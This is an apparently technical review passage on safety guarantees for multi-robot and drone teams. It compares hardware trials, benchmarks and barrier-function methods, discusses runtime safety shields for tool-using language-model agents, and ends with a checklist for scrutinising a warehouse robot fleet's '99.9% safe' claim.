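Testing the model requires real machines, and several trials from 2025 and 2026 used small Crazyflie drones in laboratories. In the payload experiments of Choi, So and colleagues, teams of three drones carried a load of about 27 grams to a goal two metres away. They succeeded in all ten scenarios, five of which had obstacles in the direct path. The researchers also flew teams of four, five and six drones in two of these scenarios. In the harder one, the team of six faced fewer obstacles, and its payload stopped half a metre from the goal.

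In the next test, a team of five and a team of three flew at the same time, each with its own payload. Each team treated the other as a moving obstacle, and the published snapshots show them avoiding each other 20 and 30 seconds into the flight. Both teams ran the same policy, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the other drones behaved differently.

A central computer estimated the state of these drones and gave each policy only its own local observation, so the flights emulated decentralised execution. The flights by Gadipudi and colleagues also emulated it, and relied on motion capture (cameras around the room that measure each drone's position).

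In *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), two drones follow a leader and must keep it in view, even when it slows suddenly. Motion capture again replaced on-board sensors, because the small drones could not carry them. One follower used the safety filter, while the other flew without it for comparison and failed to keep the leader in view. The test therefore shows the effect of one filter, but not how two filtered followers would affect each other.

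All these flights exposed the policies to real motors and air currents, but to almost no measurement error. Simulations by Choi, So and colleagues suggest that such error reduces safety. The safety rate per drone fell from 76.2% to 61.4% when the drones lost 5% of their messages, and to 52.6% when the laser distance measurements had extra noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 cm.

A hardware test can also check one of the proof's assumptions directly. Choi, So and colleagues prove that drones that are safe at each decision stay safe between decisions, provided that no drone deviates from its commanded position by more than a known distance ε and that the constraints hold with an extra margin that allows for ε. In flight, the average deviation was mostly 3 to 5 cm and always below 5.8 cm, but these averages do not show that every deviation stayed within ε.

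Even the average deviation is large compared with the space between the drones. Each drone has a radius of 9 cm in the simulation, so two centres must be at least 18 cm apart. Allowing for a deviation of 3 cm raises this to 21 cm, but the drones flew in formation with a spacing of 20 cm. If that is the distance between centres, the theorem's condition failed before the drones moved. The researchers also multiplied the commanded accelerations by 15, a factor they found by experiment. The flights are good evidence that the policy works in practice, but their success can't be attributed to the theorem.

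### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give researchers a common set of simulated tasks. Kushwaha and colleagues list Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Safe MARobosuite and Safe MA-IsaacGym, which simulate robots with constraints such as torque limits or collision avoidance. Safety-Gymnasium has navigation tasks with hazards, and SMARTS simulates traffic with several vehicles. The SafePO library provides ready-made versions of constrained learning algorithms, so researchers can compare new methods against the same baselines.

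A good result on one benchmark may be weak evidence of how a method will perform with another kind of team. Li and Azizan's MuJoCo tasks split one robot's joints among the agents, while the LiDAR tasks in the 2026 paper on constraint manifolds have separate simulated agents that sense their surroundings by laser.

The number of test episodes also differs. *SafeDiSTL* uses 1,000 starting situations for traffic, 500 per obstacle condition for transport and 128 for navigation. A policy with no failures in the 128 navigation tests could still fail in up to 2.3% of cases.

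### Which combinations are missing

The table compares the main demonstrations. "Conditional" means that a theorem exists but nobody has shown that the trained networks meet all its conditions.

| Demonstration | Largest team | Dynamics | Sensing and messages | Cooperation | Proof of safety | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16 cars in the main tests | Known car model | Reliable broadcasts of states and routes | All cars | Whole team, every step | Simulation of the same model |
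| Adalat and colleagues | 3 agents | Known finite model | Own observations, contract agreed beforehand | All agents | Whole team, every step | Simulation |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 robots or vehicles | Learned model | States of neighbours | All agents | Computer check with some gaps | Simulation |
| Qin and colleagues | 1,024 drones | Drone model with tilt | States of nearby drones | All drones, trained together | Conditional | Simulation |
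| Wang, Shu and colleagues | 1,024 simulated agents, 8 real drones | Several models | Local information, one ground computer in flight | All agents | Conditional | Simulation and laboratory |
| Choi, Aloor and colleagues | 16 simulated aircraft, 3 real drones | Limited speed and acceleration | States of neighbours | All agents | Pairs only | Simulation and flight test |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | 20 simulated agents, 5 real drones | Velocity or acceleration control | Local sensing without messages, motion capture in flight | All agents | Error bound, too weak to give a useful collision probability | Simulation and laboratory |
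| Choi, So and colleagues | 8 simulated drones, two real teams of 5 and 3 | Flat model of drones and payload | Laser sensing and messages, emulated in flight | Within each team | Conditional | Simulation and laboratory |
| *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control* | 3 real drones | Drones in three dimensions | Motion capture in place of on-board sensors | Leader may brake suddenly | Filter for one follower's view | Simulation and laboratory |

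No row combines a proof for the whole team with learned policies on separate real machines. The two methods with the strongest proofs ran only in simulation, and the real drones flew with weaker guarantees. The Robotarium comes closest. Its central filter has corrected commands to real robots since 2016, but those robots depend on the laboratory's central computer.

The table also includes no flights in which the drones located each other using only their own sensors. Most rows assume every agent follows the agreed method, and none tests a certified team among people or machines that ignore it. The table is a selection, so other researchers may have tried some of these combinations.

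Garg and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2023, counting a guarantee as practical only if its assumptions also hold in practice. By that standard, they credited shielding methods, including barrier filters, with practical guarantees, and learned certificates with only theoretical ones.

### Barrier conditions without a guarantee

A method can use the formulas of barrier theory even when the theory's proof of safety does not apply to it. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) plans paths for several agents with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a path step by step. At each step, a central program or the agents themselves correct the path to meet barrier conditions. The paper's theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 if every correction has a solution, which is the property most likely to fail in a crowded team. In maze tests,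 Ravish and colleagues report fewer violations than with an uncorrected diffusion planner, which is a much weaker claim than the theorem's.

Rogalski and Welikala (2026) state in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* that they use a barrier condition only as a heuristic. Four agents patrol a network of 50, 100 or 200 places, some of which are targets. At each step, a target's uncertainty rises by 1 if no agent is there and falls by 1 if one is. The agents don't communicate, and their goal is to avoid neglecting any target.

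At each decision, an agent estimates the uncertainty at every place in the network. The filter permits only moves to places whose estimate is at least 90% of the highest. If the highest estimate is 50, for example, a place needs at least 45. If the agent can reach only places with estimates of 20 and 12, the filter permits no move, and the agent goes to the place with 20, the most uncertain one it can reach.

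A real barrier filter loses its safety proof when no move passes its condition, but this filter never had a proof, because its condition only ranks the available moves and doesn't limit how high the uncertainty will rise later. The paper's formal definition of safety doesn't help either, because it sets the permitted uncertainty equal to the number of time steps. Each run has 500 steps and the simulation caps uncertainty at 100, so no policy could violate the definition.

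A stricter threshold would be impossible to guarantee on the larger networks. On the middle network, which has 17 targets, four agents can lower the uncertainty of at most four targets per step. Uncertainty rises at the other 13 or more, so total uncertainty rises by at least 9 per step, and some target must eventually exceed any threshold below the cap. No safe policy exists for such a threshold, so no barrier function can certify the team.

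The heuristic is still useful. Without it, the team's average total uncertainty rose from 1,736 to 3,006, the same as for agents that moved at random. The decentralised team also had 26% less uncertainty than a centralised version. But the longest time a target went without a visit averaged 1,177 steps, more than three times the centralised version's 322, and the filter is meant to prevent such neglect. (These times apparently carry over from one 500-step run to the next.) The comparison is rough because Rogalski and Welikala ran the centralised version with only one random seed.

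### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs that pursue a goal stated in ordinary language by calling tools, such as a web browser or a database, and reading the results. A search of recent preprints found no safety certificate for a team of such agents, though it may have missed one. Building one is hard because a shield needs a list of states, the possible results of each action and a set of dangerous states, and an agent that edits files and sends messages comes with none of these.

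*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes how to build a safety shield for one agent. An engineer chooses a few true-or-false facts about the task, such as whether a backup exists and whether the agent has deleted the original file. Each combination of true and false values is a state in a finite model, and the engineer marks some states as goals and others as dangerous. The method uses ordinary logs to estimate how each action changes the state, with an allowance for statistical error. It draws no conclusion where the logs contain too little data. The shield is computed from this model and filters the agent's actions over a limited number of steps.

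The certificate describes the agent's environment, so it doesn't depend on which language model chooses the actions. The researchers built a filter from the logs of a scripted agent and tested it with that agent and three language models.

With ten true-or-false facts per agent, one agent has 1,024 possible states, but three agents sharing an environment have about a billion joint states, most of which will never appear in the logs. The second agent is also part of the first agent's environment, so replacing its language model can change how often the shared facts change, and the old logs may no longer describe what the first agent faces. A certificate that holds for any model in a single-agent system can therefore depend on the other agents' models in a team. As with other shields, the certificate can cover only dangers that the facts record. If no fact records that a message contains a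 password, the certificate can't cover leaking the password.

Other work also combines language models with certificates. In the control systems described in *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a barrier filter can override a language model's command before it reaches the machine. The filter can certify where a drone flies, but not whether its instructions are harmless. *BarrierBench* (2025) instead uses language-model agents to find barrier functions for ordinary dynamical systems, and they succeed on 90% of its 100 test problems. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, warns that people are deploying language-model agents in safety-critical settings before the theory for them exists.

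### A checklist for a safety claim

Suppose a company leases teams of 40 warehouse robots and advertises them as "certified 99.9% safe". Each robot runs its own filter with a learned barrier function and receives the other robots' positions by radio. The questions below cover the claim and the proof first, because good test results can't make up for a proof that doesn't apply.

1. **What event does the figure describe?** The small print says that each robot has a 99.9% chance of getting through an hour without a collision. If failures were independent, 40 robots would all do so in 96% of hours, so roughly one hour in 25 would include a collision.
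2. **What does the theorem cover?** It guarantees that every pair of robots keeps its distance if both meet their conditions. This would cover collisions between any robots in the team, but not collisions with shelves.
3. **Is there always a safe action?** The proof relies on robots that can stop instantly. The real ones drive at 2 m/s and brake at 2 m/s², so they need a metre to stop.
4. **Has anyone checked the certificate?** The company trained the barrier function until its conditions held on all the training samples. Nobody has checked the states in between, so the function is still only a candidate.
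5. **What must each robot know, and who must cooperate?** Positions arrive up to 0.2 seconds late. Two robots that approach each other at full speed close the gap by 0.8 metres in that time, but the company's margin is only 0.3 metres. People also drive forklifts in the same aisles, and the forklifts have no filter.
6. **Is the deployed system the certified one?** The company has since given half of the robots a new navigation policy. A learned barrier function may depend on how the neighbours behave, so this change requires a new check of the old robots as well.
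7. **What did the tests test?** Ten simulated robots ran for 600 separate hours without a collision. The company counted this as 6,000 independent robot-hours, which is where the 99.9% comes from. But robots in the same run are not independent tests. Counting runs gives an upper limit of 0.5% per hour for a team of ten. Forty robots form 780 pairs instead of 45, and the simulated robots could stop instantly, so the result says little about the real team.
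8. **Did the robots do their work?** They completed 70% of their deliveries in the simulation. The company should find out whether the rest were merely late or whether some robots had blocked each other for good.

The evidence shows only that ten simulated robots with perfect brakes worked for 600 hours without colliding. To certify the real team, the company would first have to build braking and radio delay into the barrier function, then prove that the function's conditions hold. It would also have to keep forklifts out of the robots' aisles or allow for the forklifts' worst behaviour.
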